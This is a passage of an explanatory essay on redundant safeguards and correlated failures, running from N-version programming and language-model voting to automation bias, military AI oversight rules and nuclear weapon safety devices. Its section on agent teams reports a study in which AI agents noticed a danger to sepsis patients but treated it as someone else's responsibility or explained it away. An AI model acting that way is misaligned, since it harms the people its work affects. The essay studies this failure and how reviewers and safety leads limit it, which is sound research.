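| Programs voting | Failures if 10% of inputs are hard for a tenth of programs | Failures if 1% of inputs defeat 60% of programs |
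|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 0.28% | 0.65% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.68% |
| Very many | approaches 0% | approaches 1% |

In the last column, a single program gets the difficult inputs right 40% of the time. A large group almost never does, because the correct programs are outvoted. Eckhardt and Lee prove that a group cannot do worse than a single program on average if no input defeats more than half of the programs, and they consider an example like the last column highly unlikely. They were thinking of software such as flight controls, where nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure. But an enemy who designs decoys has a strong reason to look for inputs that fool most programs.

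### Making the programs different on purpose

One way to reduce shared failures is to make the teams work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing. Inputs that are hard for one method may then be easy for the other. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties under the two methods, the chance that both programs fail is

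P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than independent ones. Suppose again that a tenth of inputs are hard for each method, but no input is hard for both. The two programs then fail together on about one input in 48,000, compared with one in 8,400 for independent programs and one in 1,000 when the same inputs are hard for both methods.

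Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, because measuring it would require many programs written by each method. A designer looking for a different method may also have to accept a worse one, and its lower-quality programs can cancel the gain from diversity.

Diversity can even do net harm when programs vote. Suppose three rare inputs are equally likely. Program A fails on the first and second, program B on the second and third, and program C on the first and third. Each program gets one input right, but two programs fail on every input, so a majority vote gets all three wrong. Three copies of program A would get the third input right. When only one of two programs needs to be correct, greater diversity between equally good methods reduces joint failures, but Littlewood and Miller found no such simple rule for votes among three.

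Keeping teams apart can also cause errors. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 because the separation would have restricted discussion between software and system engineers. Those discussions help to catch mistakes in the requirements, which every version would otherwise share. Airbus chose to use separately written versions on several of its airliners. By 2001 there were no reports of a catastrophe caused by design faults in safety-critical software of this kind, but nobody could say how much the extra versions had contributed to that record.

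### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Engineers used to reserve N-version programming mostly for safety-critical systems because writing a program several times was expensive. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have started to experiment with many versions again. Designers can also ask several language models the same question and take a vote among their answers. The benefit depends on whether models from different companies make different mistakes.

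Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A designer who picks the best models may therefore be picking models with similar weaknesses.

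Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong at the same time, which Knight and Leveson counted. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an aircraft is hostile, two programs that are both wrong always agree, so a designer mainly needs to know how often both are wrong at once.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of voting, in which 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If 15 models of average accuracy had made independent errors, the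 majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

Voting among the 15 models gave an error rate of 16%, compared with about 25% for the average model and 9.5% for the best. Voting therefore still had a reduced benefit over using an average model, but for a user who already had the best model, adding the other 14 did net harm. To avoid that harm, the user would have to know in advance which model was best. That was fairly easy on this test because the strongest models led in most areas of law, but a military user may not have a realistic test for choosing between models before a war.

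For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote could not identify which one. Manrique and colleagues conclude that better models or reliable legal sources would help more than a larger vote. Some of the shared errors came from the questions themselves. A few referred to documents that the models did not have, and one contained a mistake. A faulty sensor report or an outdated map could mislead every agent in a military system in the same way.

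### Agents that check one another

A second agent can review the first agent's answer instead of voting, and object if something looks wrong. Shared errors weaken this arrangement too. Kim and colleagues had some models judge others' answers and found that the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

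Suppose an agent gets 10% of four-option questions wrong, and an equally accurate checker works out its own answer and objects if the two differ. If their errors are independent, the checker is also wrong on a tenth of the agent's mistakes, and picks the same wrong option in a third of those cases. Undetected errors then fall from 10% of questions to 0.33%. If the checker is instead wrong on half of the agent's mistakes, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, undetected errors fall only to 3%, nine times the share with independent errors.

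A checker can do net harm if its objections lead an agent to change correct answers. If the agent always accepts the checker's answer, it is exactly as accurate as the checker, so a weaker checker makes the pair worse than the first agent alone. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes mathematically when a model adopts a wrong answer from another system. If two outside systems are wrong equally often, the one whose mistakes resemble those the model was already likely to make does more harm, because the model rates such mistakes as plausible and is more likely to accept them. As with double counting in sensor fusion, the second source seems to confirm the first without adding much evidence.

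Agents also have to look for problems, and they may do so less in a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data provided made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

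Each team had a manager and eight programmers. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only five points and one point for the remaining two.

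In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety, but this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals, and the gap was clear only for Claude Opus 4.1, with smaller or less consistent gaps for the other models. A model's result on one task therefore poorly predicted how a team of the same model would behave on another.

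Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which resembles social shirking among people. They had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered that it endangered patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Some agents noticed a danger but treated it as someone else's responsibility or explained it away. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviors reduced the difference to four points.

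That adjustment is suggestive but not conclusive. The model that read the records had access to each program's results, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same explanation held consistently for only one of the five models. Keeping to an assigned part of the job is also often desirable, since an agent that freely rewrites other agents' work can cause different accidents.

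Each programmer in the basic team had a different part to build, so the comparison with a single agent shows harm from dividing a job, not from duplicating it. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried adding checks, and those results are more informative about redundancy. Some teams had a separate reviewer for each programmer, some had programmers review one another, and some had the manager review everything. None of these arrangements reliably made the teams as safe as the single agent, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The checks helped much less than a designer might expect, but the experiment does not show that they made the teams less safe.

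Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not work reliably either. Giving one programmer responsibility for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change anyone's work, was more effective. Teams did best when they had both this safety lead and a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements. With both, teams came into the range of single agents on the sepsis task with every model, and came close on the news task with four of the five. The document seems to have worked differently from the lead, since it made agents more cautious within their own parts but did not make them test more often.

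This agrees with Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, in which a group can avoid inaction by naming the person who must act. But it also makes much of the protection depend on the lead, since nobody else may catch a danger the lead misses. A team of military agents that split up target recognition, route planning and firing could likewise miss dangers that fall between those tasks. The sepsis result covers only failures to act, though, and the teams that missed more cases generally also saved more money by treating fewer patients. We can't tell from the experiment whether teams of agents would attack the wrong target more often.

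### Robots that hold back the swarm

Designers often expect a swarm to be robust because no single member is essential. If one of ten identical drones searching an area crashes, the other nine can cover its share. Alan Winfield and Julien Nembrini examined this expectation in *Safety in Numbers* (2006), using simulations and laboratory robots that stayed together by wireless contact. They listed the ways a robot could fail and worked out how each would affect the group.

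A robot that lost all power did little damage, because the others treated it as an obstacle and moved on. A robot whose motors failed while its radio kept working was more dangerous. It still signalled that it was a member of the swarm, so the others kept close to it, and it could hold the whole group in place.

Jan Dyre Bjerknes and Winfield studied the problem further in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013). Their robots had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon, which they could do only by reacting to one another. The researchers made some of the robots fail and combined the results with a reliability model. With the worst kind of partial failure, the swarm's reliability fell quickly as its size increased.

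A larger swarm has more robots that can fail, and in their analysis it also takes longer to pull away from one that has. In an example with invented figures, each robot's motors fail once in 100 hours on average, and a swarm of ten needs 15 minutes to pull away from a dead robot. The chance that another robot fails during that time is about 2%, so the swarm nearly always recovers. If the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the swarm, a swarm of 100 needs two and a half hours. On average, about 2.5 more robots fail during that time, so dead robots accumulate faster than the swarm can pull away from them.

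Adding robots does net harm here because it makes the group less likely to reach the beacon. But the finding for large swarms comes from a model that assumes the worst kind of failure, not from trials with hundreds of robots. The task also required the robots to stay together. Drones that search separate areas would not anchor one another in this way, so a spare may help them nearly as much as the simple calculation suggests.

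A swarm that never arrives fails to act, while wrongful actions are more likely to come from a member that shares false information. Under an "either" rule, where one drone's report is enough to trigger an attack, a swarm of 100 independent drones that each have a 1% chance of reporting a false target would attack by mistake 63% of the time. Requiring several drones to agree would help much less if they all used the same recognition software and saw the same misleading object.

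More recent experiments have tried to limit the influence of faulty members. In 2023, Volker Strobel, Alexandre Pacheco and Marco Dorigo reported tests with up to 24 physical robots that pooled their measurements to estimate a feature of their surroundings. Some robots deliberately sent wrong values. To contribute an estimate, a robot had to stake digital tokens, which it lost if its estimate differed too much from the others'. The misleading robots soon ran out of tokens and could no longer affect the result. This protects a swarm from a few bad members, but if most of the robots shared an error, the same rule would take tokens from the few that were correct.

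## Human supervisors and layered safeguards for AI-enabled weapons

When software helps choose targets, armed forces usually add safeguards. They limit where and when the weapon may attack, and often require a person to approve each attack. Any of these safeguards can stop a wrongful attack on its own, so together they work like the "both" rule for two sensors. They make wrongful attacks rarer but cause the weapon to miss more real targets. How much rarer wrongful attacks become depends on whether the safeguards fail independently.

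### From the map to the abort button

A drone that hunts mobile missile launchers might have several safeguards. Before take-off, an operator marks the search area on a map, sets an end time for the search and specifies the type of target. In flight, a classifier (a program trained on examples to recognise objects) scores each vehicle on how closely it resembles a launcher and ignores any below a set threshold. The software then checks each remaining vehicle's position against lists of friendly units and protected places such as hospitals. A person looks at the image and approves or refuses the attack. They can call off an approved attack until shortly before the missile hits.

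The early limits strongly affect how many errors the later safeguards have to catch. Suppose the area contains ten launchers and 1,000 civilian lorries, and the classifier flags 90% of the launchers and 1% of the lorries for attack. It then flags nine launchers and ten lorries, so more than half of the flagged vehicles are civilian. If the commander can shrink the area so that it contains the same ten launchers but only 100 lorries, the classifier flags nine launchers and one lorry. A stricter threshold could also reduce the number of flagged lorries to one, but the classifier would miss more launchers.

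Limits on time work in a similar way. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so its operator has to aim it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy can circle for over two and a half hours and search a wide area by itself. If the same fault made both weapons mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would be much more likely to find a friendly radar to attack.

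Safeguards that look separate can also rely on the same data. The drone may use satellite navigation to stay inside its area, to check its position against the list of protected places and to draw the map on the approver's screen. If an enemy sends it false navigation signals, all three may be wrong by the same few kilometres. Dust on the camera lens likewise affects both the classifier and the person looking at the image.

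### Slices of cheese

The psychologist James Reason popularised a picture of layered defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, which open, close and move as equipment breaks and people make mistakes. An accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. If the holes move independently, they will rarely line up.

If three safeguards each miss 10% of wrongful attacks and fail independently, 0.1% of those attacks get past all three. But if each misses 55% in dust or jamming, which occurs a tenth of the time, and 5% otherwise, about 1.7% get past all three. That is 17 times as many as in the independent case, even though each safeguard still misses 10% on average. Three safeguards still let through only about one-sixth as many wrongful attacks as one would, so the shared weakness reduces the benefit of redundancy but does not cause net harm.

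Decisions made far from the weapon can weaken several safeguards at once. *Perspectives on Human Error* distinguishes the "sharp end" of a system, where pilots and nurses work, from the "blunt end", where managers, regulators and suppliers control resources and incentives. If an office trains both the classifier and the crew on photographs of last year's vehicles, neither may recognise this year's. A person may also check less carefully after a machine has already checked. The Swiss cheese analogy does not capture this effect, because adding a slice does not make new holes in the others.

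### How much does a person catch?

Suppose, for illustration, that the machine misidentifies the target in 5% of cases, and that a person examining the original video without the machine's help would catch 80% of those errors. Errors would then go undetected in 1% of cases. If the person sees the machine's answer first and catches only 30% of its errors, that figure rises to 3.5%.

A person who sees only the machine's output has little chance of doing better than the machine. If the screen shows a red box labeled "launcher, 94%", the operator can reject an absurd result, such as a launcher in the middle of a lake, but otherwise has no evidence against it. A written explanation from the same software doesn't solve this, because it may repeat the mistake. To check the output independently, the operator needs information from another source, such as a second sensor or a call to the unit on the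 ground, and enough time to use it.

The right test of whether the machine has done net harm compares how well people do the job with it to how well they did the job without it.

| Arrangement | Undetected errors | Compared with a person who errs in 2% of cases alone | Compared with a person who errs in 6% of cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, with a person who catches 80% of its errors | 1% | Safer | Safer |
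| Machine, with a person who catches 30% of its errors | 3.5% | Net harm | Safer |
| Machine alone | 5% | Net harm | Safer |

A test that measured only what share of the machine's errors people caught could not distinguish the last two columns. A crew that catches 30% of errors might be much better or much worse than the old arrangement.

If the armed force would otherwise let the machine act alone, a human supervisor is the added safeguard, and even a weak supervisor reduces errors from 5% to 3.5%. A supervisor who can only refuse attacks cannot directly cause a wrongful one, though unnecessary refusals lead to missed actions. The danger is overcompensation. If engineers lower the classifier's threshold because a person will check the results, and the machine's error rate rises from 5% to 8%, then 5.6% of cases end in an undetected error, more than the 5% the machine produced alone at the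 old threshold.

The number of attacks can also change. A staff that examines 20 targets a day and errs in 6% of cases makes 1.2 errors a day. If a machine lets the staff examine 200 targets a day and the error rate falls to 3.5%, they make seven errors a day, so people near the targets are in more danger even though each decision is safer.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

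Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students use a basic flight simulator. All the students could see instruments that were always correct, and half also had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. On the events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

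This comparison covers only the events on which the aid failed. *Automation*, a report on the same research, gives more favourable accuracy figures of 88.67% with the aid and 83.68% without it. The report describes these figures as covering "non-error events" in one sentence and all events in the next. If they cover all events, the aid was a net benefit despite the omissions. If they cover only events on which the aid worked, the aid raised accuracy by about five percentage points on those events and lowered it by 38 points when it was silent. It would then do net harm only if it failed on more than about 12% of events.

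Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch found a similar effect when people worked after a robot. In a 2023 experiment, they asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others saw boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched almost all of each board and took about the same time, so the second group seems to have looked at the defects without paying enough attention to notice them. A supervisor who recorded only how long people spent checking would not have noticed the difference.

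On these figures, a person alone misses 16% of defects, and a person checking after the robot misses 34% of the defects the robot missed. If the five defects were typical, the robot and the person together would still miss fewer defects than the person alone, as long as the robot missed less than 47%. An accurate enough robot can therefore reduce the total number of missed defects even if it makes the person worse at finding them.

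People overlook some kinds of machine error more often than others. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse when they were busy. This is mildly encouraging for weapons, since a false alarm gives the operator something to examine before a wrongful attack. An operator is less likely to notice a missile that the machine never displayed. But the experiment does not show how many false alarms people would catch with only a few seconds to decide whether to fire.

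Professional experience does not remove automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers made this comparison afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing nonexistent evidence for a decision. An inquiry into a mistaken attack could meet the same problem if it relied on operators' memories of whether they had checked the machine.

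Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the AI system. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and participants' self-confidence also affected how much they relied on the advice. Basic training in AI could therefore make some operators trust it more than they should. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and trained crews might respond differently.

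### Two people watching one machine

A commander might respond to automation bias by adding a second operator. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that the crews were just as likely to miss events the automation did not report (omission errors) and to follow its wrong advice (commission errors). Training people about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. When Mosier, Skitka and others repeated the work with professional aircrews in 2001, the bias persisted, and neither training nor on-screen reminders to verify the automation helped.

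Those results could mean that two people make the same mistakes or that each puts in less effort. Experiments in Berlin measured effort directly, using a simulated chemical plant. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, gave 46 people several tasks, including monitoring an automated process. People who believed they shared this task with a partner checked the automation less often and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The effect was smaller when they expected individual feedback on their performance.

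In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey then measured how much checking pairs did together. In their 2016 experiment, 36 people each saw 144 automated diagnoses. They could verify each one by opening two sets of raw data, while other tasks competed for their time. People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average. People with a partner checked only 85, and the number declined as the experiment went on. Counting every diagnosis that at least one member checked, pairs covered 125 on average, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone.

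Two people who each made 112 checks, chosen independently, would together have covered about 137. With 85 each, they would have covered about 119. The pairs did slightly better than that, so reduced effort is enough to explain the disappointing result, even if partners did not tend to skip the same checks. With so few participants, a modest benefit from the second person could also have gone undetected. Because the automation never failed, the experiment measured how many checks people made, not how many errors they caught.

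In a later pair of experiments, the automation did fail. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, found that people who worked with a partner and expected only a team score caught 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The team did no better than one person. When people expected individual feedback, they performed about as well as those working alone, and two people together did better than one.

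The size of this effect fits the earlier arithmetic for guards. If a person working alone catches 80% of failures and each member of a pair catches a quarter fewer, or 60%, the pair catches 84% as long as their misses are independent. The loss of effort cancels the whole benefit only if a person alone catches at least 89%, or if the partners tend to miss the same failures. A second operator is therefore least useful where the first is already very good. None of these experiments clearly found that pairs did worse than individuals, so they are stronger evidence of reduced benefit than of net harm.

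Individual feedback is harder to provide in a weapon system, because real errors are rare and operators may never learn that an attack was wrong. Airport security services face a similar problem and insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A military version would need a very reliable way to keep test targets from triggering a real attack, since NORAD's test messages set off false warnings in 1980.

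### How Patriot and Aegis crews share control

Air defence crews have supervised automated weapons for decades, because some missiles arrive too quickly for a person to approve every shot. The US Army and Navy gave their crews different roles. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes how Patriot crews could set their system to fire automatically at the threats it identified unless somebody stopped it. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who studied the Patriot for many years, thought that crews had learned to react fast and trust the system. Their training was mostly routine drills, which gave them little practice at recognising when the computer was wrong.

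Crews on Aegis ships adapt the automation to each situation by entering rules, known as doctrine statements, that specify which tracks the system may engage based on features such as speed, altitude and direction. The captain can require human approval for each shot or let the ship fire automatically at any track that meets the rules. The crew can also turn a key that physically prevents the missiles from launching.

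The Navy's approach lets officers do much of their thinking before an attack, when they have time to ask what else might fit their rules. The key is also unusually independent of the other safeguards, because it works even if the computer has misidentified the aircraft. But someone has to suspect a mistake before turning it, and they usually rely on the same displays to notice one.

The two services' accidents do not prove that the Navy's arrangement is safer. People aboard Aegis cruisers decided to fire at the Iranian airliner in 1988 and at the American fighters in 2024, and a Patriot crew, not the computer alone, decided to fire at the British Tornado. The jobs also differ, since a Patriot battery facing a ballistic missile may have very little time, while a ship can sometimes wait for an aircraft to come closer or call it on the radio. The comparison does suggest that crews said to have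 "human control" can differ considerably in how much they understand, even when both have the authority to stop an attack.

### Scharre and normal accidents

Scharre's 2016 report applied Perrow's normal accident theory to autonomous weapons. It assumes that such weapons usually work and can attack lawfully in at least some situations, and asks what happens when they fail. Scharre distinguishes three arrangements:

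- In *semi-autonomous* operation, the machine stops and waits for a person's approval ("human in the loop").
- In *supervised* operation, it continues unless a person intervenes ("human on the loop").
- In *fully autonomous* operation, nobody can intervene in time ("human out of the loop").

The damage from a failure depends partly on how long it takes to correct. Scharre retells the Three Mile Island accident to show why correction can be slow. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, a repair tag covered one indicator light, and another light failed. The operators took eight minutes to discover a wrongly closed valve in the emergency cooling system and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open relief valve. Some of their actions in the meantime made matters worse. A supervised weapon that fired once a minute would fire eight times before an equally confused crew found the first fault.

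Requiring approval for each attack gives the operator more chances to notice a fault. Suppose a drone with four missiles has a fault that makes it choose the wrong target every time. Without a human in the loop, it makes four wrongful attacks. If an operator has a 30% chance of catching each error and stops the mission after catching one, the average number of wrongful attacks falls to about 1.8. With an 80% chance, it falls to 0.25. But if the display misleads the same 70% of operators every time, those operators approve all four attacks, and the average is 2.8.

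Scharre worries most that many weapons with the same software could fail in the same way at once. He accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. People also kill friendly troops and civilians by mistake, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same mistake. This variety in human error limits the size of a disaster even if it does not make mistakes rarer.

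That argument is strongest when people have their own view of the battlefield. If thousands of operators approve targets from the same software's output, an error in that output may well lead them all to make the same mistake. Scharre recommends combining people and machines wherever possible, to gain the speed of automation and the flexibility of human judgement. The experiments on automation bias suggest that this combination needs careful design, because people who see a machine's answer can lose some of the variety in judgement that makes them useful.

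Scharre acknowledges that removing the person from the loop can also have military advantages. An autonomous weapon can respond faster and keep working when an enemy jams its communications, so a force that requires human approval may miss real threats. Its commanders have to weigh those missed threats against wrongful attacks that are rarer but possibly much larger.

### Do any rules require independent safeguards?

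The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, contains the main American rules. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. Designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request more instructions. Operators need clear information about the system's status and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

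The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the earlier version of the directive never used the phrase "human in the loop", although people often described having a human in the loop as official policy. The 2023 version does not use the phrase either.

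Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces use them. The exemptions include supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles, though these still need testing and legal review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The review is a redundant human check, but the three officials may not be very independent of one another because the same working group supports all of them.

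The directive requires tests against realistic opponents and calls for designs that minimise both the probability and the consequences of failure. It does not require the safeguards to fail independently, or require testers to measure how often several fail together. It refers designers to MIL-STD-882E, a general military safety standard that puts software in a less critical category if independent mechanisms can catch its errors. This gives designers an incentive to make safeguards independent, but does not require them to do so in every autonomous weapon. Nuclear weapon designers, by contrast, have to argue explicitly that a warhead's safety subsystems are independent, because their one-in-a-million requirement depends on it.

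On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No replacement appears to have come out by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports. In the letter, Gallego (2026) also questioned whether 90 days was enough time for analysis, and warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger accidents involving weapons the Pentagon had rushed into service.

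*Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should also cover the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. This would bring an important shared cause of failure under review, because one error in that software could mislead every drone it directs and every person who approves their attacks. The paper also proposes that the American services replace their separate systems with one common layer. This would help the services work together, but it would remove some of the independence that separate systems provide, perhaps unintentionally.

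*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June that emphasises human judgment and responsibility, while also urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Other governments use similarly general terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" in Britain, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO and "meaningful human control" in a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. These phrases call for a human role but don't specify what information people should have besides the machine's output.

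The latest statement at the highest level followed Trump's meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A longer quotation in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) adds that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", without defining "major". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" in a decision to fire could describe an officer with a separate radar picture and time to call the pilot, or one with three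 seconds to approve a red box on a screen.

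## Where redundancy has prevented weapon accidents

American nuclear weapons have burned on runways, fallen from aircraft and, in 1980, been thrown from an exploding missile silo in Arkansas. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, counts 32 accidents, none of which produced even a partial nuclear explosion. Independent safeguards are part of the reason, and their record is the best evidence that redundancy can make weapons safer.

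A simpler precaution also deserves part of the credit. Crews of early bombers kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and put it into the bomb only when they might need to use the weapon. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in safety, because the weapon was incomplete until the capsule was inserted. But inserting it would have taken too long in a surprise Soviet attack, so in the late 1950s designers began sealing the nuclear material inside the bomb.

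Safety then depended on electrical switches and on engineers' poor assumptions that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuits, and that a short circuit would disable the weapon. But a short circuit could cause further damage, and charred insulation could let current reach a safety switch.

### Strong links and a weak link

In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the armed forces with the Atomic Energy Commission, set the limits Brewer describes on the probability of a nuclear explosion at one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million for each accident. Wolfgang (2012) explains in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that the limits cover any nuclear explosion stronger than four pounds of TNT. To meet them, engineers at Sandia developed a design based on isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

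Isolation means surrounding the parts needed for a nuclear explosion with a barrier that keeps out electrical and other energy. The weapon can't work unless some energy gets through, so designers fit the barrier with rugged mechanical locks called strong links.

Incompatibility means the signal that opens a lock must not resemble anything an accident is likely to produce. Designers avoid common voltages, for example, because a fallen power line might supply them. Each strong link instead responds to its own pattern, often of 24 pulses. If each pulse can take two forms, there are about 16.8 million patterns. Most strong links also allow only one try and jam after a wrong pulse, so a damaged wire cannot open one by sending pulses until some happen to fit.

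Inoperability deals with accidents severe enough to destroy the locks, or strong links. Designers include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fails early under stress. It is often a capacitor, which stores energy for the detonators and contains materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. In a fuel fire, the capacitor should fail while the strong links still hold, which Wolfgang compares to an ice cream bar melting before a steel combination lock.

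Wolfgang's example has three switches, each with at most a one in a thousand chance of opening when it should not. In normal conditions, the chance that all three fail is at most one in a billion. In an accident, designers assume that the ordinary switch is useless and rely on the other two, the strong links, which have at most a one in a million chance of both failing.

These figures hold only if the two strong links fail independently, so the links use different mechanisms. But Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that designers did not always have room to give each strong link its own weak link. In the first generation, developed in the 1970s, the capacitor that served as the weak link was sometimes so far from the strong link that a local hot spot could have destroyed the strong link first.

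Designers also keep the safeguards few and simple. Donnell calls for at least three independent safety subsystems but as few critical features as possible. He wants these features to be passive, so that they protect the weapon without having to detect anything or act. Sandia National Laboratories defines "assured safety" partly by the "most concise arrangement" of features with independent causes of failure. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, attributes the absence of accidental detonations to this approach and to simple mechanical devices, and warns against replacing them with software or AI.

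All these devices act to prevent an explosion. A strong link that jams keeps the weapon from exploding, and one that breaks open leaves it roughly as it would have been without that lock. Neither failure supplies the energy for an explosion, so in the formula *pq* + *r*, the chance *r* that the backup itself causes a nuclear explosion is close to zero. The corresponding *r* is higher for a spare engine that can burst or a loose plate that can block a reactor's coolant.

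Adding locks also makes a weapon more likely to fail when its use is authorised. If each of three locks failed to open on one authorised use in a thousand, about 0.3% of the weapons would be duds. A military commander can accept that more easily than an accidental nuclear explosion.

Safeguards of this kind can still do indirect harm if people take more risks because of them. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, called the risk of accidental detonation in sealed weapons a "negligible factor", partly because four separate mechanisms controlled them. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) also includes a briefing in which President Eisenhower heard that the probability "approaches zero". SAC wanted to keep some of these bombs in the air mainly so that they could be used quickly in a war, and such assurances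 made the flights easier to approve.

### Goldsboro, safeguard by safeguard

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 on one of these flights lost fuel through a hole in its right wing and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Five of the eight men aboard survived. Two hydrogen bombs fell out, each with the explosive power of about four million tons of TNT.

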